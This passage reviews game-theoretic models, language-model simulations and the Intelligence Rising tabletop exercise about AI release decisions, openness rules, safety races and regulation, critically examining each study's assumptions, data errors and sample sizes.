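Opening the model reduces the developer's sales but improves its reputation, at a rate *k*. The developer also pays *aw* to document what it publishes, where *w* is the model's openness. As openness increases, the cost of running the model, *c* per unit of performance, gradually shifts to the specialist. The specialist's improvements cost less on a more open model and become prohibitively expensive as *w* approaches 0.

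The bottom of the openness scale puts two release decisions next to each other, although they have opposite effects on the public. A withheld model has an openness of exactly 0 and earns nothing, while a model that the public can use only through the developer's servers has an openness just above 0 and can be very profitable.

### When the threshold changes the choice

A threshold has no effect on a developer that would exceed it anyway. Otherwise, the developer compares the penalty with what it would lose by opening the model. If the penalty is smaller, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. If the penalty is larger, the developer usually opens the model just enough to meet the threshold, because falling even slightly short would incur the full penalty. If both options lose money, the developer does not release the model.

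Qiu and colleagues give an example with a weak model, where *a* is 0.1, *k* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.05. The companies use Nash bargaining.

| | No rule | Threshold of 0.6, penalty of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Just above 0 | 0.6 |
| Developer's share, *d* | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Final performance | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

The rule makes both companies better off, and the developer never pays the penalty. The specialist agrees to give the developer 97 per cent of the revenue from the closed part because it expects an open model that it can improve cheaply. Without the penalty, this agreement would collapse, because the developer could secure the 97 per cent and then keep the model closed, which would give it 0.092 and the specialist 0.003. With the penalty, staying closed would give the developer only 0.042, so it opens the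 model. Like Laufer and colleagues' standards, the rule makes a promise credible, in this case the developer's promise to open the model.

At that share, any penalty above about 0.035 would be enough. A general formula in the paper gives a much higher figure, about 0.195, but it assumes that the model ends up with the same performance whether it is open or closed. In this example the specialist nearly triples the open model's performance, so the example is a better guide than the formula to the penalty needed.

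The result is different for a strong model, such as one with *a* = 1 and the same *k* and *c*. Opening the model enough to meet a threshold of 0.6 would lose the developer money even if it kept all the revenue from the closed part, so no penalty can make it do so. A small penalty only reduces its profit, and a large enough one makes it withdraw the model.

A lower threshold of 0.3 can work, but only with a large penalty. With an equal split, the developer gets 0.45 by staying closed and 0.08 by complying, so the penalty must be above 0.37. Compliance raises the model's performance by about 10 per cent and the specialist's payoff from 0.50 to 0.67, but the developer loses more than the specialist gains.

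Qiu and colleagues broadly agree that openness rules can benefit both companies when models are weak but at most transfer money from developers to specialists when models are strong. They recommend that penalties account for a model's performance, since the developer of a strong model may treat a small fine as a business expense.

They count greater openness and performance as benefits and leave safety risks to later work, so a rule that led a developer to publish the weights of a dangerous model would count as a success.

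### Does the model match real releases?

Qiu and colleagues claim that their results match how companies release models in practice, and they support this with two datasets on models released up to December 2024. In their game, a developer prefers to keep a stronger model closed because it can sell access without the specialist's improvements.

The first compares 15 models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, with the percentage of their components that are closed. Stronger models tend to be more closed. But the measure rates GPT-4 as 82 per cent closed and Llama 3 as 80 per cent closed, although Meta published Llama 3's weights and OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's. The scores barely reflect this difference, which matters most for whether a developer can recall a model.

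The second gives the release dates of 39 models and their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In these data, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, scored 0.872. Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 0.873 six months earlier.

The table behind this comparison contains errors. It lists Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 as closed, although their developers published the weights, and it gives two sizes of Llama 3 release dates a year apart. The Gemma 2 error is particularly unfortunate because it obscures the best evidence Qiu and colleagues cite, which is Google's practice of releasing weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones. That practice allows a comparison between decisions by the same company.

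Even with correct labels, a time lag between open and closed models wouldn't be strong evidence for the theory, because the theory is about how one developer's choice changes as its model improves, and most of the data compare different developers. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 0.845, higher than the closed GPT-4 at 0.824. The theory can explain this if Meta gained much more from its reputation for openness than OpenAI would have. But Qiu and colleagues don't estimate that gain for any company, and the theory could fit almost any choice if they could pick a different value for each company.

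Competition could also explain the pattern. A company whose model trails the leader's may publish the weights to win users it couldn't otherwise attract. The game has only one developer, so it can't be used to distinguish this motive from the ones it includes.

### Releasing a model to change the rule

*The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines whether a regulator that revises its rules when a new model appears could give someone a reason to release a model that nobody will use. The regulator is a strategic player with its own aim. After each release, it chooses the best rule for the models now available, without planning for the next one.

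The other players, Alice and Bob, are users of AI who each choose a model to act for them. In one game, their models take turns making offers to divide a sum of money, which loses value with each round of delay. The regulator chooses whether each side knows how costly delay is for the other, whether the models may exchange messages, and how many rounds they have. Its goal in this game is the fairest outcome, and an equal division scores 1 for fairness. The game has no competing AI developers.

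In the main example, Alice and Bob start with a choice of four models, and then a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, becomes available to both. The regulator always allows messages and 12 rounds, and changes only what Alice and Bob know about each other's costs of delay.

| | Before the release | After it, under the old rule | After it, under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of delay | Private | Private | Known to both |
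| Alice's choice | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Bob's choice | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Alice's payoff | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Bob's payoff | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Fairness | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.990 |

Under the old rule, Alice would switch to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the division would become less fair, so the regulator changes the rule. Under the new rule, neither player wants Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Alice still gets 0.03 more than before the release and Bob gets 0.04 less. The release helps Alice because she would have switched to the model under the old rule.

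Once the new model is available, the regulator's change of rule mostly protects Bob. Under the old rule, he would have got 0.40 instead of 0.46, and Alice would have got only 0.01 less. The regulator's response therefore doesn't cause Bob's loss, although Shapira and colleagues describe the case as manipulation of the regulator.

To find out how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues used existing records of 80,100 games between 13 language models. The games covered bargaining, trade between a buyer and a seller, and a seller's attempts to persuade a buyer. The regulator could choose from eight rules in the bargaining and persuasion games and 12 in the trading games. For each rule, the researchers calculated the average result for every pair of models and used these averages to find the Nash equilibria.

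They then took every set of two to 12 models and added each missing model in turn. This produced 53,079 simulated releases for each type of game and each of the regulator's two possible aims, fairness and efficiency. They counted a release as a "poisoned apple" if the regulator changed its rule, one player gained while the other lost, and neither player used the new model.

According to the January 2026 version of the paper, a new model often helped one player and hurt the other. In about a third of those cases, neither player used it. New models often improved the result when the regulator wanted efficiency, but often made it worse when the regulator wanted fairness. If the regulator kept its old rule after a release, its score fell in roughly 40 per cent of cases.

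These rates are less certain than the number of simulated releases suggests, because every simulation reuses the same 80,100 games. That is an average of about 17 games for each combination of model pair and rule. In the main example, the regulator changes its rule because of a 0.014 difference in fairness, which a few unusual games might produce. The models are also old, and the newest, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025.

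Nobody in the simulations decides whether to release a model. Shapira and colleagues test every possible added model without subtracting the cost of building or releasing it. The rates therefore measure how often an opportunity for manipulation exists, not how often a developer would take it. A developer would need to predict the regulator's response and gain enough from the new rule to justify the release.

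Across the simulations, giving the regulator the power to ban only a few models made poisoned apples more common. A ban can work in a particular case: in the main example, banning Gemini 1.5 Pro would restore perfect fairness. But the power to ban also gives the regulator many more combinations of rules and bans to choose from (792 in the bargaining game, with seven models and up to four bans), so its best choice before a release is more likely to differ from its best choice afterwards. Poisoned apples became rarer only when the regulator could ban many models, including the new one.

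## Users, developers and regulators as a population, and as language models

In most of the games described so far, players work out their best move from the payoffs. In an evolutionary game, each player occasionally compares itself with another and tends to copy it if it is doing better, so strategies that earn more spread through the population. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to firms racing to dominate a field of AI. Later studies add users and regulators who also copy each other, and some use language models to play the roles.

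### Firms that copy what pays

In Han and colleagues' model, two firms race to develop AI over many rounds. In each round a firm is either safe or unsafe. Safety costs money, and an unsafe firm works *s* times as fast as a safe one. The firms split some revenue every round, with more going to the faster one, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A firm that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *r*, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. The model has no users, and it represents the regulator only as a probability that an unsafe firm gets caught and loses that round's revenue.

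A firm follows one of three strategies. It can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move. Now and then a firm looks at another one and adopts its strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*β* × (other firm's payoff − own payoff))).

The number *β* measures how strongly firms respond to success. At 0.1, the value in the main examples, a firm has a 50 per cent chance of copying one that earns the same and a 73 per cent chance of copying one that earns 10 more. Firms also occasionally switch strategies at random, so no strategy disappears for good. Han and colleagues calculate how much time a population of 100 firms spends with each strategy dominant.

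Suppose the race is short, so the prize matters far more than the revenue along the way. Suppose also that unsafe firms work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and that *r* is 0.6. The table shows a firm's average payoff per round, in units of the prize divided by the length of a safe race.

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm safe | 0.50 | 0 |
| Firm unsafe | 0.60 | 0.30 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones whenever *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33 in this example. But safety spreads by copying only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78, because only then does a safe firm earn more on average than an unsafe one against a rival equally likely to be either.

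Copying can therefore lead to a worse result than calculating. When *r* is between 0.67 and 0.78, a firm facing a safe rival does best by being safe too, so universal safety is a Nash equilibrium. But a population of copiers still drifts towards being unsafe, because a safe firm that meets an unsafe one gets almost nothing.

### When regulation helps and when it only delays

The two thresholds divide short races into three zones. Above 0.78, firms become safe without a rule. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they become unsafe although they would all earn more by being safe, so a rule that enforces safety helps them. Below 0.33, they earn more by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety would only slow useful innovation. With more than two firms in a race, the middle zone grows and the top one disappears, because a single unsafe firm can beat all the safe ones.

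The regulator in the model can't do much about the middle zone. In a typical example the prize is worth 100 per round and the whole market's revenue is 4, so losing a round's revenue hardly matters to a firm that expects to win. Han and colleagues find the same result for short races even if a firm that gets caught also loses all its later revenue. Given the payoffs in the table, a rule would have to take away about 44 per cent of an unsafe winner's prize, on average, for safety to spread.

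The middle zone also depends on the assumption that nobody gets the prize after a disaster, so a safe firm gets nothing even if its unsafe rival wins and then fails. If the surviving firm collects the prize instead, and the two firms' disasters are independent, the same calculation puts the middle zone between 0.58 and 0.59, so it almost vanishes. A company whose rival has just had to withdraw a dangerous model would presumably win some of its customers, so the truth is probably between these two cases.

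Long races have the opposite problem. The prize is so far off that firms base their choices on revenue per round, and monitoring now affects those choices. Suppose the regulator catches half of all unsafe rounds, *r* is 0.2, safety costs 1 per round and the market is worth 4. If the rival is safe, a firm earns 1 by being safe and 0.96 by being unsafe. If the rival is unsafe, it earns 1.8 by being safe and 1.2 by being unsafe. Both firms therefore choose safety and earn 1 each, although they would earn 1.2 each if both were unsafe. Han and colleagues suggest that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

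That advice follows only if the firms' payoffs are all that matters. The model defines "social welfare" as the average payoff of the firms in the race. An extension of the model spreads the damage from a disaster among those firms, but not to anyone else. A delay that is needless for the developers could still be worthwhile for the people a faulty AI system would harm.

Part of the over-caution result also seems to come from an omission. In the text, a firm's risk rises with the share of rounds in which it is unsafe, but in the payoff table a firm that copies an unsafe rival bears no risk, which makes copying look too attractive. Under the published payoffs without monitoring, these conditional firms displace unsafe ones once *r* passes 0.25, although being unsafe earns more until *r* reaches 0.5. If conditional firms bear the risk too, they displace unsafe ones only above 0.5, and the over-caution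 disappears. The example with strong monitoring doesn't depend on conditional firms and still holds.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people played a version of this race with the same payoffs per round, no monitoring and an average length of nine rounds. The maximum risk of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), an evolutionary model with strong copying predicts 98 per cent unsafe choices in this game when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent when it is 90. Among the 338 people in the analysis, the share of unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 per cent groups.

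The evolutionary model fits these players best when *β* is 0.01, which means that a player copies someone earning 10 more only 52 per cent of the time. With copying this weak, the theory's sharp thresholds mostly disappear. But the theory describes where a population ends up after a long period of copying, and these players had one short race.

### Giving a regulator a reason to enforce

In most of the models so far, the regulator enforces its rule automatically, but *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) makes enforcement a choice. It models three populations that learn by copying: users, who trust and adopt an AI system or don't; developers, who comply with safety rules or don't; and regulators, who enforce the rules or cut corners. Each interaction involves one user, one developer and one regulator, so developers never compete for the same user.

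In the numerical examples, a user gets 4 from a safe product and 4*ε* from an unsafe one, so an unsafe product still benefits the user if *ε* is positive and harms them if it is negative. A developer earns 4 if the user adopts its product. Compliance costs it 0.5, and it loses 1.5 if an enforcing regulator catches it breaking the rules. The regulator receives 4 in funding if the user adopts. Enforcement costs it 0.5 if the technology is easy to check and 5 if it is hard, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5.

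With these payoffs alone, a regulator always does better by not enforcing, because it gets its funding either way. Developers then have no reason to comply, and users adopt unsafe products if *ε* is positive and adopt nothing if it is negative. Higher fines don't change this, because the regulator doesn't impose them.

One remedy is to reward regulators for catching developers who break the rules. If the reward is 2 and every user trusts AI, regulators gain from enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from complying when more than a third of regulators enforce. Once most developers comply, regulators have few violators to catch and stop enforcing, so developers stop complying and the cycle begins again. In Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, rewards alone don't create trust if unsafe products harm users.

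The other remedy depends on users. Suppose they can see each regulator's record and adopt AI only when the regulator enforces its rules. The next table gives a regulator's payoff when developers comply.

| Users adopt | Cost of enforcing | Regulator enforces | Regulator cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the regulator does | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Only if the regulator enforces | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
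| Only if the regulator enforces | 5 | −1 | 0 |

In the second row, regulators lose their funding if they are lax, so they enforce the rules, developers comply and users adopt. This happens whether *ε* is positive or negative, and without any reward. In the third row, enforcement costs more than the funding it protects. Conditional trust can then reduce adoption, because users wait for checks that regulators can't afford. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments pay for the capacity to test large models, since testing needs expensive computing and scarce experts.

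The regulator in the second row enforces the rules only because its income depends on adoption, as it might if a levy on sales funded it. A regulator with a fixed budget would lose nothing when users left, and would go back to cutting corners unless someone rewarded it for catching offenders. Users also have to notice the regulator's record and care about it. Under the same payoffs, enforcing benefits the regulator only when more than an eighth of users respond to its record, so a market that starts with no trust can stay that way.

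Users of frontier models have little reason to punish a developer for harm to third parties, such as the victims of cyberattacks. A later evolutionary model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), also considers only the risks that users bear. It treats trust as checking less often and finds that when users trust AI companies completely, the companies can shift more and more risk onto them.

### The same game played by GPT-4o and Mistral Large

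In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the roles of user, developer and regulator to language models to see whether players that can read and reason would behave as the evolutionary model predicts. Many of the researchers also worked on Alalawi and colleagues' paper. GPT-4o played all three roles in some games, and Mistral Large did in others. Each prompt described the game and its payoffs. The players could not communicate, and they played either once or for ten rounds.

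The two models behaved so differently that neither supports the theory. The table shows the main tendencies in single games.

| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust doesn't depend on the regulator, enforcement costs 5 | Developers and regulators cut corners | Users mostly refuse to adopt | Users adopt, developers comply, regulators enforce |
| Trust depends on the regulator, enforcement costs 0.5 | Users adopt, developers comply, regulators enforce | As in theory | No adoption, compliance or enforcement |
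| Trust depends on the regulator, enforcement costs 5 | Mostly no adoption, compliance or enforcement | More trust and compliance than in theory | As in theory |

Some of these departures are more serious because they give up a sure gain. In the first row, Mistral Large's regulators spend 5 to protect 4 in funding that they would have received anyway, so they end up with −1 instead of 4. In the same row, GPT-4o's users refuse the product when *ε* is 0.2, although even an unsafe product is worth 0.8 to them and refusing is worth nothing.

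Mistral Large's non-cooperation in the second row is easier to defend, because non-cooperation and full cooperation are both Nash equilibria there. The evolutionary model selects the better equilibrium, full cooperation, while Mistral Large ended up in the worse one. This difference comes from expectations about the other players and is not necessarily a mistake.

Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, which brought the results closer to what theory predicts for a single game. Mistral Large's players cooperated less at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues had expected repetition to help cooperation, as it does in many other games, but it did so for only one of the two models.

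They also gave players personalities, one role at a time, in the setting where enforcement is cheap, trust depends on the regulator and unsafe products harm users. The theory predicts full cooperation in this setting. With a personality in the prompt, both models mostly chose not to adopt, comply or enforce. However, in games with a cooperative developer or a risk-taking user, users sometimes trusted AI even though the other players didn't cooperate. GPT-4o's users also showed some trust when the regulator had a personality.

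Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models mix the payoffs with attitudes from their training data, such as public distrust of AI. A simpler explanation is that the models may sometimes have got the arithmetic wrong, and the study includes no test to distinguish the two. Its table of settings also omits the number of repetitions, so it is hard to know how much of the difference between two settings is due to chance.

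### Newer models, and whether they understand the game

Pham and colleagues' August 2026 study returns to the two-firm race with newer models and a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, so it has no users or regulator. Before interpreting any behaviour, the researchers asked one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Such a model can give plausible answers in every round without tracking which firm is ahead.

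Describing the same game through different stories changed this model's share of unsafe choices from zero to about a third. Pham and colleagues did not test the newer models on the full set of questions, so the behaviour of those models may also depend on the wording.

The researchers then had seven newer models play the race and compared them with the people in the earlier experiment. They also trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice and measured how much the prediction depended on the rival's last move.

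| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Share of the prediction due to the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |

Three Gemini models were unsafe 73 to 83 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano's average was the closest to people's, but unlike them it mostly didn't respond to what its rival had just done. The figure for Opus 5 is misleading in another way. Opus 5 was unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its rival behaved the same way, so the rival's last move just reflects the level of risk.

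Opus 5's average of 33 per cent suggests that it was nearly always safe at the middle level too, where the evolutionary model predicts the opposite. These choices would earn two identical players the most. In a nine-round race, two firms that are always safe get 59 each. Two that are always unsafe get about 61 each on average if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but 27 if it is 60 per cent. Opus 5's choices may reflect skilful play, or it may simply become cautious when a prompt mentions a high risk.

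People also varied much more than Opus 5. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play into 11 patterns. People played all 11, while Opus 5 played only two. Running Opus 5 more often would therefore not reproduce the range of decisions that a group of executives might make.

### What such play is evidence of

Panda and Reddie argue that language models playing wargames provide data about language models, not about people. They were responding to experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three leading models played out nuclear crises and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Panda and Reddie find this unsurprising because the published writing on nuclear strategy that models are trained on deals mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with how to back down.

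A later article in War on the Rocks, the site that published their essay, offers a different explanation. Its authors had models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The countries avoided war both before and after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear when the researchers then told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They suggest that escalation comes from the objective rather than the model's disposition, but they had only three cases with a few runs each. They also acknowledge that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, one being that only his players chose from a menu of moves.

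With only a few runs, results can depend heavily on chance. If none of a case's three runs escalated, the true rate of escalation could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An older study of the same question, *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), ran a crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. When both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, armed conflict broke out in 1 of the 20 games. It broke out in 4 when one leader had those instructions and the other had a goal that justified starting a war, and in 14 when both leaders put their national goals above peace. The difference between 1 and 14 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference at least as large as that between 1 and 4 would appear about a third of the time even if the instructions had no effect.

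So objectives clearly can matter, although this doesn't rule out an effect of training data. Pham and colleagues find something similar in the AI race, where telling a model that its company's executive likes risk rather than avoids it raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, appetite for risk, as tested before the race, barely predicted how they played.

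This is a serious problem for anyone simulating a release decision. If the prompt tells a simulated chief executive to win the market, an early release mostly reflects the prompt, because the designer has supplied the payoff that the exercise was supposed to reveal.

Panda and Reddie's objection is weaker if the question is about the models themselves. The War on the Rocks article accepts that games between models say little about how people would fight, but it expects teams of people and AI systems to make future decisions and argues that researchers should study how the AI part behaves. A lab that asks a model whether to delay a release, or a regulator that uses one to decide which developers to inspect, has good reason to test whether the advice changes when the same facts are reordered.

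### Runs and controls

Language models make it easy to repeat a game many times. Hogan and Brennen's software can play an exercise about an AI incident in under a minute, while a small group of people takes 20 minutes or more. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) collected almost 32,000 decisions from models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The number of decisions can overstate the sample size, however, because each decision in a game depends on earlier ones. Pham and colleagues therefore count races instead. One of their comparisons contains 2,790 decisions but only 150 races. If the decisions within a race were closely linked, treating them as independent could make the margin of error look about four times smaller than it is.

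The number of games a researcher needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a simulated lab delays its release in half of all games when the regulator rarely catches violations, and in 70 per cent when it usually does. The researcher needs about 93 games under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the true increase is only from 50 to 55 per cent, the researcher needs close to 1,600 under each condition. Researchers can rarely run either number of games with human players, but they can do so with language models in a few days.

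More runs of one model don't remove its bias, though. The War on the Rocks article compares this to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives the same wrong answer every time. It recommends varying the model, the company that made it and the prompt. Pham and colleagues' results suggest further controls for a game about AI release: a version with no regulator, the same choices under neutral names, different stated objectives for the lab, and questions that check whether each player knows the state of the game. A language model used as a referee also needs to be varied and tested, since Epstein's study found that changing only the adjudicator could change an exercise's published findings.

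Even a well-controlled result must be compared with how people behave before it can support a claim about real labs. Data on human players exist for the two-firm race, and Pham and colleagues first reproduced the original analysis to check that they were using the data correctly. Neither Alalawi and colleagues' paper nor Buscemi and colleagues' has a human benchmark for the three-way game between users, developers and regulators, so nobody can yet say whether the wary users simulated by GPT-4o or the dutiful regulators simulated by Mistral Large are closer to their real counterparts.

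## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise about a race to build very powerful AI. Participants play two AI companies and two governments that might restrain them. Few of the formal models include a developer, a rival and a government that all make choices. The game has no team for the public, attackers or smaller AI companies.

Shahar Avin got the idea for *Intelligence Rising* in 2017 from a three-person role play that "did not end well", according to the game's project page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The first versions had almost no rules. Players could attempt anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox write in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) that the results depended heavily on the facilitator's worldview and that free play made patterns hard to find.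 The later versions have fixed teams and rules for AI research.

### Teams, rounds and ways to win

One government team plays the United States and the other plays China. The companies are usually Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Most teams have two or three people. In the 2019 design, a president and a defence chief ran each government, and a chief executive and a head of the AI lab ran each company.

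A game has four to six rounds, each of which represents two years and takes about half an hour to play. Each team has a budget and scores for hard power (its military), soft power (its influence) and cyber power. It also has an AI "talent" score that combines researchers, data and computing power.

In every round, a team assigns its talent to projects and takes two policy actions, which it describes in its own words. It might lobby a government, poach a rival's staff or propose a treaty. At least one action must be public. Teams commit to their choices without seeing anyone else's, and the facilitator then resolves them together, using dice and judgement.

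The game's technology tree shows which advances depend on which. It has one branch for language and another for systems that learn by trial and error, each with four levels. The AI at the top would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and is either a single system that pursues goals or a large collection of specialised services.

The players' introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list two ways to win. A team can develop a top-level system safely, or get one of its powers three points above the next highest and keep it there for a full round. Everyone loses if a top-level system turns out to be unsafe, or if a shared score called global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to 0.

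### A company develops and deploys a product

Suppose Alphabet has five points of talent and wants to develop the General Language Model, a first-level technology. It rolls one die for each point it assigns, and a 5 or 6 is a success. If one success is enough, assigning all five points gives it an 87 per cent chance. If it assigns two of them to safety research instead, that chance falls to 70 per cent, and the safety research has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding. The five points and the single success are assumptions for this example, but the game does include this trade-off between safety and speed, as does *Racing to the Precipice*.

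Alphabet can negotiate with the other teams before committing. The American government might offer lenient rules in return for safety work, or Tencent might propose a joint safety project.

If the roll succeeds, Alphabet gains a point of talent and can build things with the model. One option is a product called Prompt Continuation, which adds a point to its budget. Another is Automated Propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. In the next round, Alphabet assigns talent to the product it chose and rolls again. The published rules describe no separate step for releasing the product, so a company that wanted a staged release would presumably have to propose one as a policy action.

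A new product can also create what the game calls a concern, such as disinformation or unemployment. If no team deals with the concern, global stability may fall. The damage is an externality, because the company keeps the extra budget while all four teams share the damage.

In the same round, Tencent may try to steal the research or hire away the people behind it. The American government may tax the company, regulate its product or fund more research. But a government that waits to see the product can't respond until the next round, two years later in the game. It can act in time only if it anticipates the product or learns about it during negotiations.

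When a team reaches the top of the tree, the facilitator usually asks whether it wants to deploy its system or delay. If it deploys, a dice roll typically decides whether the system is safe. When several teams deploy, each one rolls, and a single failure is enough for a bad ending. If two teams each have an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that both systems are safe is 64 per cent.

### How the facilitators compiled their findings

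*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which together took almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 participants. AI companies arranged four of the games, think tanks and other non-profits arranged seven, and university courses arranged another seven. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

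The evidence is the memory of three senior facilitators, Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox. They filled in a form describing the main events after only 17 of the games, and there was also a report to the client for about a quarter of them all. Each facilitator reread his own notes and listed what he had learned. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which the facilitators grouped their answers. The groups included 12 clusters of recurring behaviour.

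This procedure reduces the risk that one person's memory dominates, but it doesn't reliably show how often events occurred. The study mostly describes frequency with phrases like "most games" or "quite a few", and it doesn't count how many of the 17 forms recorded each event. The facilitators had also exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three strangers would be. The facilitators acknowledge this, and point out that they designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper.

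### Companies that talk about safety

Companies in the games stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally, according to the preprint *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). The published article reports that companies put most of their talent into research that would unlock the next level. As they approached the top, they hurriedly started the safety work they had skipped, or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. Some signed agreements not to push the technology further, then secretly broke them.

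When all research was public, companies almost always raced. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly found that teams can cut more corners when they know each other's capabilities. But the Intelligence Rising study doesn't compare these games with similar games where research was secret, so it can't show that openness caused the racing.

In the finding most relevant to release decisions, no team ever delayed deploying a top-level system because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. If facilitators had offered it in 40 games and no team had delayed, the true rate of delay could still be as high as 7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The influence of the game's rules is a larger source of uncertainty than the small number of games.

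Suppose a company's system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, and another round of work would raise this to 80 per cent. If the company waits, a rival may end the game by deploying first, with a system that is also 60 per cent likely to be safe. A win is worth 1 to the company and a disaster is worth 0. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the company's choice depends on how much it values a rival's win.

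| Chance the rival deploys first | Deploy now | Wait, if a rival's win is worth 0 | Wait, if it is worth 0.5 | Wait, if it is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

A company that doesn't care who wins should always wait. But under the slides' rules, a team gets no credit for a rival's safe system, so a player who takes them literally should wait only if the rival has less than a 25 per cent chance of deploying first. That player has no reason to wait in the last round, because there is no later round in which to deploy. Teams often reached the top level in the last round, so the game's end may explain part of the result.

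Gruetzemacher and colleagues find the lack of delays notable because many players knew about AI safety. But players were also asked, in the slides, to behave as their characters would. A player who would personally have waited may have deployed because they expected a chief executive to. Avin and colleagues had noticed earlier that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but not of what the head of a technology company or an AI lab cares about. The result is therefore better evidence of what informed outsiders expect from AI companies than of what the companies would do. Results from the four games arranged by AI companies might be more revealing, but the study doesn't report them separately.

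Teams playing companies seemed more willing to leave a system unbuilt than to withhold one they had finished. In some games, players paused development before the top level to check that their systems were safe. The facilitators credit these pauses with preventing disasters, though they think such caution may be less realistic.

### Rivals who finish together, or attack

More than one team often reached the top level in the final round, because a company had published a breakthrough that others could use, a team had stolen the research, or the facilitator had announced that someone else had made the same discovery. Most race models have a single winner, and in those models a developer that withholds its system keeps it off the market. In Intelligence Rising, a team that withheld its system might only reduce the number of dice rolls from two to one.

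In "quite a few" games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying, usually by hacking and sometimes by military force. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that has fallen behind can only gamble on its own weaker technology, but a player in *Intelligence Rising* can also damage the leader's data centres, steal its system or blockade Taiwan to cut off its supply of chips. Announcing that a powerful system is about to launch could therefore provoke an attack. The facilitators became much more worried about such attacks over the years, especially where no treaty protected the trailing side's independence.

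The rules partly explain the theft, because cyber power is one of the few resources every team has and secret actions make it easy to use. But the rules don't require the losing side to start a war.

### Governments that act too late

Government teams usually responded to problems after products had caused them. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching the top level. By the fourth round, global stability had typically dropped from 7 to 2 or 3. Strong early policies didn't always solve the problem, because governments sometimes turned to other matters. They rarely prioritized auditing AI labs, even though companies often secretly broke their promises.

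This result comes partly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead and cause trouble unless governments act early. The players could choose whether to act early, and in most games they still fell behind after the same cycle had repeated several times.

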